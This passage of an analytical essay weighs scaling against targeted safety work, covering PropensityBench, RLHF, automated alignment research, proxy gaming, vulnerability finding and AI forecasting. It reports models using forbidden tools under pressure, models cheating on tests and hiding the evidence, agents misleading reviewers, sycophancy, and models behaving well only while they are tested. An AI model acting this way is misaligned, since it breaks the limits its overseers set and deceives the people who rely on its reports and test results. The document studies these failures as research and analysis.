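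*PropensityBench* avoids much of this problem by giving every model the dangerous skill in the form of a simulated tool. Each of the 979 scenarios has a task, a safe tool and a forbidden tool. The model's instructions state that both tools would complete the task and explain the harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returns an error. The model receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, such as a closer deadline or a threat to replace it, and it fails if it ever uses the forbidden tool. Each scenario is run with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests.

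The table shows how often nine of the twelve models used the forbidden tool. The last column shows the results when the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
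| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models said no in more than 99% of cases on average, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain these failures.

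General capability doesn't explain much either. *PropensityBench* reports a correlation of about 0.10 with LMArena ratings, but the meaning of the sign is unclear because the text describes a correlation with safe behaviour and the chart's caption describes one with harmful behaviour. With only twelve models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.50 to +0.64, so the result rules out only a very strong link.

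Comparisons within one company are more informative. The larger Llama model behaves better than the smaller one in every column. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool under pressure about half as often as its predecessor, o3-mini. But Google's newer Flash model used the tool ten times as often as the older one when there was no pressure, and only somewhat less often under pressure. A newer or larger model may therefore behave better or worse, depending on what else its developer changed.

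Some of the good behaviour seems to come from narrow training. Under pressure, o4-mini was almost four times as likely to use the forbidden tool when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, so it had probably learned to avoid alarming words more than harmful consequences. It also used the forbidden tool in 4.3% of the biology scenarios but 31.3% of the cybersecurity ones. *PropensityBench* suggests that developers may not have trained models against some of the behaviours it tests, such as copying themselves, which would also explain uneven results. The test is artificial, though, since real tasks usually offer some other safe option, such as asking a person for help.

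Other tests of behavior also provide little evidence that scaling helped. More capable models tended to behave worse in the fictional blackmail and leak scenarios that Wang and colleagues used (ρ = −0.44 among the original 21 models), and models trained with more compute tended to lie more under pressure.

### How human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did more than any other method to turn language models into usable assistants, and it is the hardest to classify as either alignment research or general training. In RLHF, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced an early version in 2017, for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. For example, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short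 clips looked better.

For a chatbot, the training usually has three steps:

1. People compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that

   probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

   If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for instance, the reward model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A.
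3. Developers train the chatbot to increase

   average reward − β × (distance from the original chatbot)

   where β controls how far its answers may drift from what it would have written before.

The reward model in RLHF is a proxy for what people want. It doesn't record why a rater preferred an answer. One rater may choose an answer because it is honest and another because it is clever, and the training encourages both qualities, so RLHF can count as both safety and capability research.

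OpenAI's results with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained in this way, show how large the effect can be. In 2022, OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so greater size can't explain the preference.

How much RLHF spills over into capabilities depends on how capabilities are measured. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards, so a capabilities score built from such exams would show almost no spillover. But the trained model is much easier to use, and if usefulness counts as a capability, as Hendrycks thinks it should, the spillover is very large.

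### Safety progress or spillover?

Christiano defends the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people, perhaps with AI help, judge its actions by their expected consequences, and then train it towards the actions they rate well. In his view, someone had to get the basic version working before researchers could study its flaws. He expects simple versions to run into serious trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system that behaves well in training might do irreversible harm later. He also rejects the idea that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

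On this view, RLHF is safety progress if it helps researchers find and solve those harder problems. Chatbots that people like better aren't enough.

A commenter in the same discussion made the opposing case, arguing that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. Testing the model before and after RLHF would not measure this effect.

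The commenter probably gives RLHF too much credit. ChatGPT used a newer model than the original GPT-3, and it was free and easy to use. Christiano himself thought that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that RLHF mattered little commercially. The InstructGPT results partly support him. Raters preferred models trained only by imitation to the original GPT-3, but they preferred the models with RLHF to both.

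Another reply in the discussion doubts that RLHF depended on the safety researchers. It notes that John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2021 list and whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning, and it argues that he would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway.

If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers caused less of both the harm from faster capabilities and the safety benefit. Suppose they brought RLHF forward by one year. They are then responsible for better-behaved chatbots and the investment boom both arriving a year early. Someone who uses this argument to excuse them for speeding up capabilities can't also credit them with everything RLHF has achieved since.

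The same reply also contains an argument against the early work having had much impact: most follow-up research on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3. If the methods needed more capable models, starting early helped less, and some of the later gain came from safety research and scaling together.

RLHF may also have tied good behaviour to capability, which Ren and colleagues would count in its favour. The evidence for such a tie is mixed. MT-Bench scores correlate more strongly with capabilities among chat models (78.7%) than among base models (64.2%), but the panels are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Howe and colleagues' results are more suggestive, since larger models seemed to learn more from the same safety training. For sycophancy, however, more capable models did worse with or without fine-tuning.

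RLHF may even encourage sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

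It makes most sense to divide RLHF by what the raters reward. Meta did this with Llama 2-Chat, training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training for helpfulness is general-purpose training with some safety benefits, while training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a targeted safety method, even if the algorithm is the same. Many developers don't publish such a division, so outsiders can't tell how much of a released model's improvement came from each.

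### Training away known failures

Experiments on a fixed model show more clearly what targeted training can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, another name for proxy gaming. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and used the results to plan the next attempt. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

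For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks of the same failure. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 43%. If it makes no progress on one, the overall score is zero. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test. In a separate experiment, training against only one benchmark didn't lead to improvements elsewhere.

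Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays out conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour in another.

The models stayed the same size, so growth can't explain these gains. Spillover from greater general capability is also unlikely to explain them, because half an hour of training, mostly on data built from the model's own answers, probably didn't add much of it. The study's check for spillover is incomplete, however. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but this wouldn't rule out a method that made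 the model more capable.

These methods came largely from alignment research. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. On power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a family of methods that grew out of RLHF. When the researchers removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though a single run of each kind is weak evidence. Scaling also helped, since a less capable model might not have been able to do the research.

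Anthropic also compares the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and six human proposals closed 20%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the agents could learn from more than 150 attempts, while the researchers submitted their ideas without testing them. The agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one.

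A smaller experiment with a leading model is more relevant to progress in released systems. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

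The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's benefit, because Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on that same Petri test. The released model may also have had other training since the early version. Even so, the 65% shows that a small amount of targeted data can greatly change the behaviour of a very capable model without making it larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also reports that an automated system for safety fine-tuning reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

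Some developers' own figures also show improvement between generations. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses were deceptive in typical ChatGPT conversations, down from 4.8% for o3. OpenAI chose the test, and because the models differ in many ways, the figures don't show what caused the drop.

Targeted work deserves most of the credit for better behaviour on common failures that have good tests. Targeted methods have large effects when the model is held fixed, developers use them in their products, and scaling alone hasn't reliably helped. Here, training on safety preferences counts as targeted work. Anyone who counts all of RLHF as general-purpose training would have to credit both targeted work and general training.

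The verdict doesn't cover failures that nobody has a test for. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its newer title describes the result better because it specifies well-characterized failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now produce many of their models' most valuable skills.

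### Proxy gaming

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a high score, even when the model gets it through a trick. Two studies that share authors with the 2021 list looked at how this changes with scale, and their results differ.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against reward models of different sizes and used a separate, larger reward model as a stand-in for what people really want. If d measures how far training has moved the chatbot from its starting point, the true reward followed

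true reward = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward rises to a peak of about 1.36 at d = 2.7, and falls back to zero at d = 7.4. The proxy score can keep rising all the while. Larger reward models gave better results before the decline began, and larger chatbots didn't game the proxy any more than smaller ones. Growth therefore helped when it improved the proxy.

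Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt got a less encouraging result in the same year when they tested agents in four simulated environments whose rewards were slightly wrong, such as a traffic system that rewarded the wrong measure of congestion. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the intended goal. Sometimes behaviour changed abruptly once an agent passed a certain level of ability. Because the flawed reward stayed the same as the agents improved, they became better at exploiting it.

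Coding agents are often in the second situation. Developers can reward an agent when its code passes automated tests, but an agent that is good at programming can also find ways to pass the tests without doing the work.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the testing software, obtained answers it wasn't meant to see and tried to hide the evidence.

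GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't reliably estimate its ability. METR normally reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but it had little reason to want this finding exaggerated. R&D World quotes OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as acknowledging cases of cheating and of invented research results.

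The problem isn't new, and models often seem to know that they are breaking the rules. In June 2025, the same organisation reported that o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. When the testers asked o3 whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no all ten times.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. The company had worked specifically on this problem, so targeted training is a likely cause. But agents using a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, still cheated in the study by Chen and colleagues. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%), even though the model had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

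In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In 10, it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the methods the study reports came from a cheating attempt. The rate can't be compared with METR's results because the tasks and rules were different.

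The verdict on proxy gaming is "no gain or worse". No single test has tracked it since the list named it in 2021, and part of the apparent increase may come from harder tasks and better detection. But the highest rate METR has detected in a public model was in a leading 2026 system. Chen and colleagues found that targeted training can reduce reward hacking in a 2-billion-parameter model, though a model that small can't find many of the loopholes that a leading coding agent can.

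## Is progress on cyber defence and forecasting anything more than general capability?

Language models have become much better at finding software flaws and forecasting events, mainly because their general capability has improved. The gain still counts as progress on these two problems, because the goal of the systemic safety pillar is useful applications of ML, and a more capable model is usually more useful.

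Ren and colleagues define AI safety research by goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Much of systemic safety would fail that test, although Hendrycks worked on both that paper and the 2021 list. Finding flaws in code requires understanding code, so a program's scores on this task will follow general coding ability even if only defenders ever use it. We therefore learn little from a high correlation with capabilities. It is more useful to ask whether defenders prevent more harm with a new skill than attackers cause with it. If they do, the world is safer, even if the skill came from general capability gains.

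### Finding flaws

Hendrycks and colleagues feared that people would fine-tune models for hacking, giving attackers many options that require almost no effort. They asked for clearly defensive techniques partly because they thought attack and defence might come to overlap less. So far, the most visible progress has been in finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers can exploit, where attack and defence overlap almost completely.

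*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025. One of the researchers was Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 list. Two versions of Firefox later, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

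The second Firefox figure comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on a programme that gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview. In the first month, Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The change of model probably explains most of the rise in the Firefox figure from 22 to 271, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

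The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tried several of them on a copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that every model found something worth fixing. One model discovered a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150, and the model output for the whole two-week exercise cost less than £1,000. The exercise required no new defensive technique, which again suggests that the results came mostly from general capability.

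### Fixing them

Software remains vulnerable until the flaws that defenders find are fixed. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message that Coopersmith (2026) sent to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates.

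| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports.

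That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and minor flaws can wait. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of them may be false alarms. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't count installations.

Defenders are mostly short of people. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. AISI's staff had a similar problem on a small scale. Having a model read source code took the least effort to set up, but it produced so many exaggerated warnings that it took the most human time overall. Attackers have less need to sort through warnings, because they need only one flaw that works.

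Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This is closer to the patching that the 2021 list asked for.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard claimed 421 patched flaws while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic reported in May that reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had confirmed a serious rating for 62.4% of the supposedly serious flaws they checked. The two severity comparisons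 suggest that about four in ten of the model's serious ratings are wrong.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* says that almost nothing had been patched and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. It also says that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If that is right, the skill is more widespread than Anthropic implies, and restricting one model gives defenders less of an advantage.

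### Growth in offensive skill

AISI measures offensive skill partly with tasks in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

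By May, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had also completed AISI's other simulated attack, which no model had done before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. If this length doubles every d months, then

growth per year = 2^(12/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cyber tasks, or growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year, and the two newest models were above even that trend. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks, so offensive skill has grown at about the same pace as general programming skill. This is consistent with the strong link between general capability and performance on WMDP's cyber questions.

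Real networks are harder targets than AISI's simulated ones, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But strong defences may not be enough for long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the company's first "Critical" rating for cyber capability. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web page. OpenAI was assessing its own model, though a company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that delays its product.

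### A test for defensive advantage

We can't subtract one trend from the other, because AISI measures attacks in hours of expert work and Anthropic counts patches. It is more useful to compare how long each side needs. Let F be the time defenders take to find a flaw, fix it and get users to install the fix, and let H be their head start, the time before attackers have an equally capable model. Then

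exposure = F − H, or zero if F is less than H

With a five-month head start, a flaw that takes three months to deal with is never exposed, while one that takes nine months is exposed for four. Developers can therefore help by shortening the time it takes to deal with a flaw (F) or lengthening the head start (H).

Staged access lengthens H. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It trained the model to refuse more often for everyone else. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards are targeted work, but OpenAI admits that they can also slow or stop legitimate defensive work, which lengthens F.

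A developer can't delay attackers for long if anyone can soon download a similar model. AISI found that a recent open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber skill, compared with six to ten months for earlier ones. If the shorter gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, defenders' head start ended between August and November. By early November, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The head start was probably long enough for Firefox but too short for many smaller projects.

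The best evidence of a defensive advantage would be fewer successful attacks, or attacks that cost more to carry out. The number of known vulnerabilities can't show this. Epoch AI studied a spike in severe vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 major organisations, and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of it. Such a spike might mean that companies are clearing out old flaws, or that attackers have more published flaws to use against people who update late.

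The verdict is "mainly scaling" for finding vulnerabilities and "cannot be told" for whether defenders have gained more than attackers. I suspect well-staffed companies are ahead of attackers and volunteer projects are behind, but none of these figures measures actual break-ins.

### Forecasts against expert forecasters

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), by Zou and colleagues including Hendrycks and Steinhardt, introduced an early forecasting benchmark. It paired questions from forecasting tournaments with dated news articles, so that a model could read only what had appeared before the event. The models did far worse than human forecasters, but their performance improved with model size and access to the news.

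In 2024, Phan and colleagues, also including Hendrycks, made an early claim that a language model had beaten the human crowd on 177 past questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus reviews this claim in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 of its own analyses. The model's Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Recalibrating the model's probabilities lowered its score to 0.0934, but nobody recalibrated the crowd's. The result also did not replicate on a different set of questions.

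Testing forecasting ability on past questions is risky because a model may have seen the answers in its training data or in a misdated article. Metaculus therefore compared AI systems with professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. The professionals scored better in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that they were still ahead and projected that AI models would overtake them by mid-2027.

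Specialised systems have advanced faster than that projection, which covered models given a standard prompt. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that no AI had won the cup before.

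These results don't prove that AI forecasts better than the best people. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with current systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself warns that the adjustment gets less reliable over time.

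Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where the current price or crowd estimate is already a good forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested reliably beat the market price it had been given. A system could therefore score well on these questions by staying close to that price. The Metaculus Cup is also limited, because many top forecasters don't enter and the questions cover only about four months.

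### The model and what developers add to it

Forecasting systems usually consist of a general language model and a scaffold, a program that guides the model through its research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which one such system started three helper agents and read 16 websites within two minutes. After five minutes, it estimated a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040.

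The table shows what happens when developers change one part of a system. The results come from Metaculus's synthesis, and some are second-hand. Peer scores compare forecasters who answered the same questions.

| Change | Result | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Newer general model | About 0.9 peer-score points gained per month | Live questions |
| Scaffold added to GPT-5 | 5 to 11 peer-score points gained per question | Live, top five systems |
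| Search removed | Brier score 3.6 times as high | Live questions |
| Probabilities recalibrated | Brier score 0.016 lower on yes-or-no questions | Correction to tournament forecasts |
| Open model fine-tuned on resolved questions | Metaculus baseline score up from 38.6 to 45.8 | Past questions |

A good scaffold is worth about six to twelve months of progress in general models, since 5/0.9 ≈ 6 and 11/0.9 ≈ 12. This estimate may be too high, because the five best systems in a tournament will have had some luck. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models about six months behind specialised ones.

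Search makes the largest difference. If the 3.6-fold increase applies to the Brier score of 0.100 that the same system achieved on 64 live questions, its score without search would be about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. So even a very capable model forecasts badly without recent news. But search is now a standard feature of general models, and no single search provider gave a consistent advantage.

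Most winning systems also average several forecasts. If each forecast has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average of k forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Averaging five forecasts removes only 16% of the variance if their errors correlate at r = 0.8, but 48% if they correlate at r = 0.4. This is why developers combine models from different companies, whose errors are less alike.

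Hendrycks's Effective Altruism Forum post predicted that forecasting would be only loosely linked to intelligence and that better retrieval could help. It was right about retrieval but looks wrong about intelligence, because in the first four quarters of Metaculus's tournaments the choice of model mattered more than anything else. Simple systems that used a leading model reached the top five, and better prompts couldn't make up for a weaker model. A system that one man built in less than 150 hours won the September cup, beating four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The verdict on forecasting accuracy is "mainly scaling", with targeted work adding a lead of some months.

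### From forecasts to decisions

A more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L. It is worth taking if the probability p of the loss satisfies

p > C / L

If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 10%. Correcting a forecast from 8% to 12% therefore changes the decision, though it improves the Brier score by only 0.07 if the loss occurs. Correcting a forecast from 40% to 60% improves the score by 0.20 in that case, but the decision stays the same because both forecasts are above 10%.

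Real precautions rarely work perfectly, so leaders also need to know how the probability would change if they acted. That calls for a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a war if a government imposes sanctions. According to Astral Codex Ten, tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now working on a better test. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead leaders about the effect of sanctions, because governments tend to impose them when war is already likely.

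Institutions have started to buy AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy them, and that the startup Mantic has worked for the British government. Neither fact shows that the forecasts improved anyone's decisions. One developer turned $35 into about $1.9 million on a prediction market through skill, luck or both, but that gain came from other traders' losses.

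The evidence closest to the list's goal is a study of 991 people, cited in Metaculus's synthesis, in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The study measured the forecasts, not what people did with them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI startup Preseen, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. A government could test whether AI forecasts improve decisions by giving them to randomly chosen planning teams and comparing the results of those teams' decisions with those of other teams.

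The verdict is therefore "cannot be told" both for better decisions and for the list's other request, systems that raise considerations leaders have overlooked. Mantic's co-founder claims that the most advanced models can now write their own questions about the future, but there is no established test of whether these are the questions a leader needed. Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that accurate tools could lead people to rely on them too much or take more risks, and forecasting contests don't measure either effect.

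### Spillover when the product is a capability

For other problems on the list, capability spillover is a side effect that a careful researcher can try to avoid. But a tool that finds vulnerabilities is itself a capability, so requiring zero spillover would rule out the tool. The formula for differential safety progress isn't much help either. If a new general model finds twice as many flaws as its predecessor, and that is exactly the increase expected from its greater capability, it gets no credit under the formula, even if defenders used it to make a browser much safer.

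For systemic safety, spillover is better defined as whatever the work adds for attackers, or adds to general capability beyond the protective use. Training a model to write working exploits then has a large spillover. Checking vulnerability reports, writing patches and getting users to install them has much less, though attackers can study a patch to learn about the flaw it fixes. These tasks are also backlogged, so a researcher who speeds them up is likely to add something that a more capable model alone would not.

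Forecasting has no attacker in the sense that cyber defence does. Two rival governments with more accurate forecasts might avoid a war that neither wants, a hope expressed in the 2021 list. But an aggressor could also use better forecasts to choose when to strike. Recalibrating a system's probabilities or testing it on conditional questions adds little to its other abilities, whereas a better general research agent would be useful to almost anyone.

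## What does the division of credit imply for the list's theory of change?

Scaling has improved several things that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* expected researchers to have to fix. This changes where safety research is most useful, but it doesn't undermine the paper's case for doing it. Anyone choosing a problem now also has to estimate how much of it further scaling would solve anyway.

### How research was meant to lower risk

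A theory of change describes the steps by which an activity leads to its intended result. For the 2021 list, the activity is safety research and the intended result is fewer accidents and catastrophes.

Part of the theory is that researchers who start early can influence a design before it becomes fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1984 report on aircraft development, which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to safety early in development. The internet began as an academic tool designed without safety or security in mind, and decades of patches still haven't made it secure.

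An early start also gives people time to find mistakes. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring countries the same one. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that safety methods need years of testing as well as expert review.

Another step in the theory is that companies have less reason to take shortcuts on safety if research makes it cheaper. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Regulators can also set stricter and more detailed requirements once methods for meeting them exist. Without such methods, regulators tend to act only after a disaster.

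Finally, a larger research community can deal with more hazards as they appear and build more layers of protection. The paper illustrates this with slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. If four layers fail independently, and q₁ to q₄ are the shares of hazards that they miss, then

share of hazards that get through = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄

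Four layers that each miss 10% of hazards let through one in 10,000. Halving any layer's misses halves the number that get through, whether the improvement comes from a safety method or a larger model.

The layers may not fail independently, though. Suppose that in 1% of cases all four fail together, for example because a model recognises when people are testing it and behaves well until they stop. About 1% of hazards then get through, roughly 100 times as many as before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a primitive version of this problem, in which simple digital organisms evolved to "play dead" during monitoring and behaved differently afterwards. If greater capability makes such behaviour more likely, better scores for each layer don't guarantee better overall protection.

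### Steps with and without evidence

The best evidence for starting early comes from work on dangerous knowledge. Models that never saw the dangerous text in training resisted retraining for much longer than models that had to unlearn it. But developers have also protected finished models, for example with input-output classifiers. Early decisions matter for some problems, but this evidence doesn't show that the 75% figure for aircraft also holds for ML.

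There is plenty of evidence that it takes time to learn whether a safety method works. Researchers recovered knowledge that had supposedly been removed from models, and four people got past every stage of Anthropic's public challenge to its classifiers. The tests need checking too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that several of the field's most-cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent audits.

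The comparison with Kempe is limited because his proof stayed the same while mathematicians examined it, whereas AI systems change every few months. A defence that survives five years of attacks on image classifiers may still fail on an agent that browses the web.

We know roughly what resources a few methods require. Anthropic's classifiers needed about a quarter more compute when the company first described them, and a small set of training examples was enough to change an early Claude model's behaviour considerably. Adding safety instructions to a prompt takes almost no resources, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that prompt-level changes reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10% on four benchmarks.

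The claim that cheaper safety measures ease competitive pressure has much weaker support. The Boeing case shows that companies under pressure take shortcuts, but it doesn't show that cheaper safety measures would have prevented those shortcuts. A company might use the savings to move faster.

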